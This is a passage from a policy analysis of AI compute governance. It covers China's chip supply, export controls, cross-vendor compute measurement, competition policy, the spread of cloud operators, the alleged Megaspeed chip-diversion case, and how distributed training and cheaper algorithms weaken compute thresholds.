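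Even so, 81,000 H100e is enough to train a very large model. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for frontier models, in about 36 days. China's shortage of chips limits how many such models its companies can train, and how many people can use them, much more than it limits a single company's ability to train one.

Chinese developers are already using these chips. TechNode, a trade publication, reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that Ascend 950s handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

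Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. Epoch AI's projections for a new building at Horinger imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would power roughly 560,000 of them. Huawei will probably make about 320,000 in 2026 for all its customers.

The shortage also limits Huawei's influence abroad. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has postponed the international launch of its AI chips. Foreign operators that object to American conditions therefore have few Chinese chips to switch to for now. Chinese companies still depend heavily on foreign operators. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to them at 1 million H100e in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year.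 In the same forecast, made before the November rule on remote access, that capacity reaches 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

### Do export controls speed up substitutes?

Ball argues that American controls appear to have made China redouble its efforts to build its own chip industry. He considers an alternative supply chain inevitable, and thinks that once it exists, compute governance will no longer be viable as a tool of foreign policy. New requirements such as on-chip monitoring would give other countries another reason to want an alternative supply chain.

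China might have sought substitutes for American chips even without US export controls. Its government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, years before the United States restricted AI chips. It has also discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, which is hard to explain if the controls were its only reason for wanting substitutes. But the controls may still have made this long-standing policy more urgent.

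Another reply is that China remains short of chips whatever its ambitions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since those chips would provide more than three times as much compute as Huawei's expected output for 2026. But the article goes too far in claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a fortyfold increase would be enough to reach half, even if Nvidia tripled its own output over the same period.

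Export controls on Nvidia chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, but controls on lithography machines and advanced memory limit how many of those customers Huawei can supply. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand from the Nvidia restrictions will do little to raise its output in the next year or two, though it may encourage investors to fund new factories.

Ball's argument is strongest on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Developers who can't get them have to fix the problems themselves. DeepSeek's work on Ascend chips makes them more useful to every later customer, and equipment controls can't prevent that.

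The controls have probably sped up some Chinese substitutes while keeping total Chinese compute well below what it would otherwise be. That trade-off is reasonable for a government that mainly wants to slow China down before 2030, but poor for one that wants permanent influence over how Chinese companies use AI. Ball also notes that leading supporters of the controls hope to keep China from using AI widely across its economy, which takes far more chips than training frontier models. Even they don't expect the controls to stop that training.

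### Who gains from Chinese rules on AI services

China is a useful test of operator-side rules because it has several chip vendors but few large operators. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) lists Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as the main Chinese clouds. Two of them also design AI chips.

Chinese AI law mostly applies to companies that provide services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China responsible for the content their systems generate. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. DeepSeek has the same obligations whether it runs a model on Nvidia or Huawei chips, so the change of supplier has not reduced Beijing's authority over the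 service.

These measures are an incomplete test because they have no compute threshold and exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. They show that rules on services can still work when the chips change, but not that a regulator can reliably measure training on half a dozen kinds of hardware.

The durability of these rules doesn't help the United States either. Beijing can regulate Alibaba as an operator and Huawei as both an operator and a vendor, because both companies are in China. If it wanted meters in Ascend chips, it could order Huawei to build them. Washington loses influence over Chinese companies as they stop needing American chips, and it gains no authority over their data centres.

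ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs know-your-customer checks to learn how China uses compute and gets round existing controls. These checks would help with Chinese customers of American clouds but would reveal nothing about a company renting Ascend chips from Huawei in Inner Mongolia. To learn about that company, Washington would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence or whatever Beijing agrees to share. In the work on Horinger, satellite images gave only an estimate of capacity with a fourfold range, and no information about which models the site was running.

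Governments that share an interest in safety could still benefit. If the United States and China agreed to report their largest training runs, each could collect the figures from its own operators, whatever chips they used. But neither government would be obliged to believe the other's figures, and Ansari finds that the technical means of checking such reports are the least developed.

### Measuring the same work on different chips

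Rules for operators can legally apply to any hardware. A duty to identify customers or report incidents is the same whatever chips an operator uses, but a duty that depends on the amount of compute is harder to apply, because someone has to convert each chip's capacity into a common unit.

A chip's peak speed can mislead because it depends on the bit length of the operations. Meta's MTIA 400 performs three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. American rules use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so the chip counts as 4.5 H100s. For training a model in 8-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to only three. A limit set in TPP would therefore overstate the capacity of a cluster of these chips by half when it is used for 8-bit training.

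Chips with the same TPP can also differ in memory speed. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, but the 950DT moves data to and from memory 2.5 times as fast. That makes it much better at generating text, which requires reading the model's parameters again and again. Epoch AI cautions that its conversions are approximate and most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic than on memory.

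Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed an operator can use. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TPUs sustain about 90 per cent of their rated speed on common language models, against 70 to 80 per cent for GPUs. Large training runs usually achieve much less, but the difference between the chips would still matter to a regulator. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably sustain a smaller share of their rated speed.

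A customer could train a model in 8-bit arithmetic on 100,000 Ascend 950s for 30 days. If utilisation fell from 40 to 25 per cent, the total would fall from just over 10²⁶ operations to about 6.5 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold.

Inspectors who estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity use also need to account for the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An actual H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. An inspector who assumed that Horinger was full of H100s would overestimate its capacity by roughly two thirds.

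Another problem is that the operator of an in-house chip is often the only source for its specifications, so it could understate the chip's speed to stay below a threshold. Nvidia has a commercial reason to advertise high speeds, and thousands of customers can check them. To check a chip that never leaves Microsoft's data centres, a regulator would need to benchmark it or have an auditor do so. Methods that recognise training from a chip's activity would also need recalibrating for in-house chips. Ansari describes one that compares the number of multiply-accumulate operations with the total number of instructions, a ratio that depends on how much work a chip does per instruction.

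There is a way to measure training compute without knowing the chip. For a standard language model,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, all in use for every token, would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens on any hardware. But only the developer normally knows both numbers. A regulator could ask the developer for the formula's result and compare it with the cloud's estimate, then investigate large differences. Small differences would be normal.

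### A different computing technology

All the chips discussed so far are digital and spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers. Some researchers are developing alternatives, such as chips that compute with light or with continuously varying voltages. None supplies a measurable share of AI compute today, so this case is speculative, but it reveals assumptions in the current rules.

TPP would be hard to calculate for some of these designs. An analogue chip represents a number as a voltage or the brightness of a beam of light, so its precision depends on noise and it has no obvious bit length. A vendor could argue for 4 bits and a regulator for 8, and the regulator's figure would give twice the TPP. TPP also counts only multiply-accumulate steps, so a chip designed for models that mostly add and rarely multiply could be very useful and still have a low TPP.

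The foundry rule could fail to cover such chips. It applies to logic made on advanced processes, but optical components often come from older production lines that many more factories can run. If those factories could do without American equipment, the rules based on American technology would also have no legal basis for covering the chips.

Operators would still have to identify customers and report incidents, but regulators would find it harder to identify the operators. If a new technology cut electricity use by 90%, a cluster with the capacity of 100,000 H100s could fit into an ordinary industrial building with a 13-megawatt supply. Rules based on a developer's revenue or a model's abilities would be affected least, because they don't depend on what a chip does or how much power it uses.

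### Competition policy and Nvidia's dominance

Vendor-side governance is easiest when one company supplies most of the chips, but competition authorities exist to question that kind of concentration. Belfield urges them to pay more attention to compute, partly for reasons that also make it attractive to AI regulators. Compute is physical and easy to count, and an authority can require a company to share or divide it more easily than talent or data.

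Regulators have already stopped Nvidia from expanding once, when it tried to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs many chipmakers license. Nvidia offered commitments to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found them inadequate, British and American regulators also objected, and Nvidia gave up the deal. In 2024, according to press reports, the US Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia made it harder for customers to switch to other suppliers. The OECD says competition enforcement in AI compute has been limited so far, though some investigations are under way. Its concerns include dominant companies bundling products in ways that disadvantage competitors.

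Competition remedies can conflict with AI governance, but how much depends on the remedy. Suppose an authority stopped Nvidia from favouring loyal customers, and its share of new chips fell from 65 to 40 per cent. A monitoring feature that only Nvidia had adopted would then cover 30 per cent of capacity after 14 months instead of 49, assuming world compute kept doubling every seven months. The foundry rule would lose almost no coverage, because most of Nvidia's rivals also use TSMC. If the authority instead separated Nvidia's networking business from its chip business, the number of chip vendors would not change.

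A government can regulate chips through several vendors, provided they are few enough to supervise and it has legal power over each of them. Five American vendors of equal size would give the US government the same coverage as one, though it would have to carry out more inspections and deal with several versions of any on-chip mechanism. Going from one dominant vendor to five would also be a great success for competition policy. Chip regulation and competition policy would clash seriously only if the new vendors were numerous or based in countries that refused to cooperate.

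Relying on one vendor has its own risks for a regulator. If Nvidia became essential to export enforcement, the government would have a reason to protect it from competitors, and Nvidia could cite that role in an antitrust case. The foundry rule already favours established designers over start-ups.

Competition law could also hinder a common standard. Belfield lists hardware security agreements among the subjects competition authorities might examine. If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed privately to put the same monitoring system in their chips, customers could complain that the companies had colluded to deny them an alternative. Companies would face less legal risk if a law required the feature and a public body set the standard, with new vendors free to use it on the same terms.

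## If operators multiply and chip suppliers stay few

In this scenario, a few companies still supply nearly all the AI chips, but many more companies and governments run them. Ownership was becoming more concentrated up to the end of 2025, when the five hyperscalers' share reached 71 per cent. Epoch AI ended its comparison there because its figures for early 2026 weren't final. Even so, chips could spread to more operators for several reasons.

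### Why more organisations might run AI chips

OpenAI and Anthropic need a lot of computing hardware but own little of it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A contract with a customer that large can get a new cloud company started, because lenders will accept the promised rent as security. SpaceX rents the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic and also rents capacity to Google.

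Governments are buying chips too. *On Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter from ornncompute, a company that sells compute price indices, reports that Canada has a $2 billion strategy, India is assembling a national pool of more than 38,000 chips, and Japan has committed ¥10 trillion to AI infrastructure by 2030. Most of these programmes are small by global standards. If India's chips average the speed of an H100, they make up about 0.2 per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2025. Canada's whole budget would buy some 67,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or 0.3 per cent, with nothing left for buildings or power.

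Developers could also build and own their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 15 per cent of the world total. If they had owned all of that compute, the hyperscalers' share could have been as low as 56 per cent. A regulator would have had only two more operators to oversee, and both already have duties as frontier developers. Whether a fall in the hyperscalers' share makes AI harder to govern therefore depends on which firms gain share.

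### Nvidia's interest in having many buyers

Nvidia's biggest customers are becoming its competitors, since Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI chips. Small cloud companies don't design chips and have less power to bargain over prices.

Nvidia has helped some operators grow. It owns shares in CoreWeave and invested another $2 billion in January 2026. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an initial order worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia would buy, until April 2032, any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $6.3 billion would rent about 55,000 H100s for the whole period. The guarantee makes lending to CoreWeave less risky, and CoreWeave can spend the loans on more Nvidia chips.

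As an investor, Nvidia could require the cloud companies it finances to check their customers and install Nvidia's location software. But if CoreWeave turned away a suspicious customer and found no replacement, Nvidia might have to pay for the idle chips under its guarantee. The guarantee does have the advantage that CoreWeave would lose less by refusing the customer. A government that relies on Nvidia to vet operators should at least know which of them Nvidia has financed or guaranteed.

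### How many operators would a rule have to bind?

Suppose the five largest operators' share falls from 71 to 40 per cent, and 60 other firms have 1 per cent each. To cover 80 per cent of compute, a government would have to bind the five largest and 40 of the others, which makes 45 firms. In general,

firms needed = 5 + (target share − 40) ÷ share of each smaller firm

for any target above 40 per cent. If the smaller firms had only 0.5 per cent each, the number would rise to 85:

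| Share of compute to cover | Vendors, end of 2025 | Operators, end of 2025 | Operators, smaller firms at 1% | Operators, smaller firms at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 70% | 2 | 5 | 35 | 65 |
| 80% | 2 | About 12 | 45 | 85 |

The hyperscalers could lose this much share and still grow quickly. If the world's compute keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow almost elevenfold in two years. The five companies' share would fall to 40 per cent if they took about 37 per cent of the new capacity, roughly half the proportion they have been taking. Their fleets would still be six times as large as before.

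Even the smaller firms would have a lot of compute. One per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000 H100e, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 15 days at 40 per cent utilisation. After two years of growth at the same pace, 1 per cent would be more than 2 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Covering 80 per cent would therefore leave out 20 firms, each able to train a very large model. That may be acceptable for a rule meant to collect statistics or slow a whole country's AI industry. Partial coverage is much less useful for preventing a single dangerous training run, because the developer needs only one willing operator.

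### Customer checks, inspections and jurisdiction

With more operators, a customer that wants to avoid KYC checks has more places to try. Suppose each operator has a 2 per cent chance of being careless or dishonest, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is unreliable is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where *n* is the number of operators. This is about 10 per cent for five operators and 73 per cent for 65. The 2 per cent is invented, but the chance rises steeply for any similar figure. Regulators could reduce the danger by licensing operators and having them share warnings about customers, which is easier to organise among five companies than among 65.

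The cost of compliance is a fairly small problem. An operator renting out 200,000 H100s at $2 an hour would earn about $3.5 billion a year if all of them were in constant use, and a $5 million compliance team would cost 0.14 per cent of that. For the Norwegian company with 10,000 chips, the same team would cost about 3 per cent of revenue. A regulator could reasonably hold all 65 firms to the same standard and set simpler rules for much smaller operators.

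Inspections would take more work. The seven largest owners are American companies, so the US government can obtain their records wherever their machines are. A Malaysian company with a data centre in Malaysia has no such tie to the United States, and American inspectors would need the Malaysian government's cooperation to enter. If that government owned the cloud, it would have to let foreigners inspect its own property.

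How much jurisdiction the United States loses depends on where the new operators are based. If the five largest operators remain American and half of the other 60 are too, American companies would still run 70 per cent of the world's compute. If all 60 were foreign, the American share would be 40 per cent. To regulate foreign operators, Washington would have to rely mostly on the origin of their chips, as it does in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

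### What chip vendors could still do

All 65 operators would still get most of their chips from Nvidia, Google and a few others. A government could therefore require these vendors to sell only to operators that agree, in their purchase contracts, to inspections, customer checks and location verification. This would work even where the government couldn't regulate the operators directly.

A government could also ask vendors to give operators with good compliance records priority for scarce chips. The threat of delay would stop working if chips became plentiful. This system would also give a private company a lot of influence over which countries can build AI industries, so the government should publish the criteria for priority.

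Vendors' order books could also help governments find the operators. With 65 firms and new ones appearing each year, a regulator might not know who has a large fleet until it sees who is buying chips. The Megaspeed case shows why server makers and distributors would also have to report their sales and pass the same conditions on to their customers.

### Megaspeed as a test

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Congress asked Huang about, has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Whether it rented chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies is a separate question from whether it helped to send chips to China without a licence. American rules did not forbid such rentals before November 2026, but helping with unlicensed shipments to China would have been illegal throughout.

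The best public evidence on Megaspeed's business is a set of internal records from 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed for an article that The Straits Times carried as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The 110 entries add up to about $13.3 billion, but they include deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so the total does not measure sales. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed's suppliers had any licences they needed.

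Megaspeed placed some of its largest recorded orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, although press reports often describe Megaspeed as buying from Nvidia. These orders included 6,516 servers with Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, or about 52,000 chips if each server had eight. Another order, worth $804 million, was for 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips.

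Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer, and its agreements closely match the orders. One covers 2,248 modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in one of the orders. A supplementary agreement, listed among the Alibaba deals, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules, which is the 16-bit speed of one of Nvidia's large racks of 72 Blackwell chips. So Megaspeed was probably buying particular machines for Alibaba to use.

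Alibaba may also have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of about $3.45 million for each Blackwell system, while the GB300 modules cost Megaspeed about $3.2 million each. If these were similar machines, Alibaba bore much of the cost of ownership even though a Singapore company operated them. The November 2026 rule is based on who uses the chips, so five such racks would now be enough to require a licence. A rule based only on who owned the chips would not have captured Alibaba's role.

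The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline of the investigation. Company statements and the internal records fill in more of it:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation | Government statement |
| February 2025 | The server maker Super Micro starts blocking Megaspeed from its business | Super Micro's statement |
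| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Government statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company | Government statement |
| July 2025 | Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary orders the 249 GB300 modules | Internal records; delivery unconfirmed |
| November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | Official rule |
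| December 2026 | Prosecutors link Megaspeed to smuggling | Allegation in an indictment |

A month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, Megaspeed ordered some of Nvidia's most advanced systems elsewhere. The Entity List restricts other suppliers too, because anyone exporting American-controlled items to Megaspeed now needs a licence, which the government will refuse by default. But the government took another 17 months to list Megaspeed. If the world's compute doubles every seven months, it would have grown more than fivefold in that time.

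According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the Entity List decision cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual instance of it. Apex is also on the list. Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) reports that Alibaba calls its inclusion "erroneous" and denies diverting chips.

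The smuggling allegations became more specific on 8 December 2026, when the US Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, and two men formerly associated with Super Micro (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for. They value the servers in the whole alleged scheme at more than $2.5 billion.

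Nobody has proved these claims in court. One of the Super Micro defendants has pleaded not guilty, and the other is a fugitive, as is Shao. Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, nor Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Huang had told Congress a week earlier that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

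The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department stopped its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). According to the official statement, the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection. Both accounts could be true, since agencies often step back when prosecutors take over a case. House Democrats asked the commerce secretary to provide, by 1 December, records that would show whether Nvidia had contacted investigators, according to EconoTimes. A Republican senator wants the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what it had told the company (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

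Huang also had an undisclosed personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. This was a conflict of interest, because his company had to decide whether Megaspeed was a safe customer. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). A government that depends on vendors to vet operators should still require them to disclose such relationships and let someone else decide.

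A KYC duty on Megaspeed would have produced a record of its dealings with Alibaba, assuming the company complied. It would have been little use against smuggling if Megaspeed was involved, as prosecutors allege. A physical count of the servers, or location checks on the chips, would have depended less on Megaspeed's honesty. The vendors and server makers could have supplied the list of hardware to look for, but no single company had the full list.

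### Training one model across many sites

A developer can also spread a single training run across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training when one organisation coordinates the work across distant sites, and decentralised training when many contributors supply computing power without a central coordinator. No project had fully achieved decentralised training by 2025.

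Both usually rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Over an ordinary internet connection, the chips can spend most of their time waiting for this exchange. In one example from Kryś and colleagues, a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60, so chips that exchange after every step work only 6 per cent of the time. New methods let the copies go much longer between exchanges. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips work 97 per cent of the time.

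Large companies already train models across several sites because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. The decentralised projects are far smaller, and their models of about 10 billion parameters did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Training such a model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold.

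The gap may be narrower for reasoning models. Developers improve these models by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing but needs little communication between machines, so computers in different places, including some that consumers can buy, can share the work.

Kryś and colleagues still expect hyperscalers to keep leading. The new methods change where a developer can use its chips, but they don't reduce the number it needs. Hyperscalers can adopt any method that works and afford chips with fast, expensive memory. For the same reason, Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips will remain relevant.

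Training across many sites weakens rules that depend on finding one large site. If one organisation distributes its training this way, a government can still regulate that organisation, and a rule that counts its total compute would apply wherever the chips are. Fully decentralised training would be harder to regulate, because no single company could report the run or stop it. Rules on chip vendors would still limit how much hardware the contributors could obtain.

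### When a smaller fleet is enough

Cheaper training is a more general threat to compute governance, because it reduces the number of chips that a developer needs for a given level of capability. At 40 per cent utilisation, it takes about 32,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of four every year, in line with Ball's estimate, the number of H100s needed to train an equally capable model after *t* years is

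32,000 ÷ 4ᵗ

| Years from now | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 500 |

The estimate is uncertain. If the gain were only twofold a year, reaching 500 chips would take six years instead of three. Faster chips would shorten the time in either case.

When training needs fewer chips, the effect on operator-side rules is similar to having many more operators. A university or a small cloud could host the last of these runs, while only a company with a large cluster could host the first. Five hundred H100s fit in 63 servers and draw about 640 kilowatts before cooling, so they would be hard to find from satellite images or electricity records. A Chinese customer could also rent them abroad without a licence, since they fall below the American limit on remote access of about 760 H100s. Regulators could lower their thresholds as training needed fewer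 chips, but they would then have to check many more customers with harmless purposes.

Vendor-side rules would also become less effective, because smaller leaks would matter more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Those chips could support about 20 of these training runs at once today, and about 1,300 after three years of fourfold annual gains. An on-chip limit would have a similar weakness, since even a small number of older chips without it would be enough to train the model.

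The most capable models would not necessarily need fewer chips, because a company with 32,000 H100s could use the same better algorithms to train a much stronger model than before. Governments could therefore still use compute to monitor the frontier, but they would lose control over each older level of capability as it became cheap to reproduce. How much that loss matters depends on what the older models can do and how well society has prepared for them.

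Running a model for millions of people would still take a large fleet of chips, so rules on big operators could continue to cover widely used AI services. But a small group that trained a model for its own use could avoid those rules.
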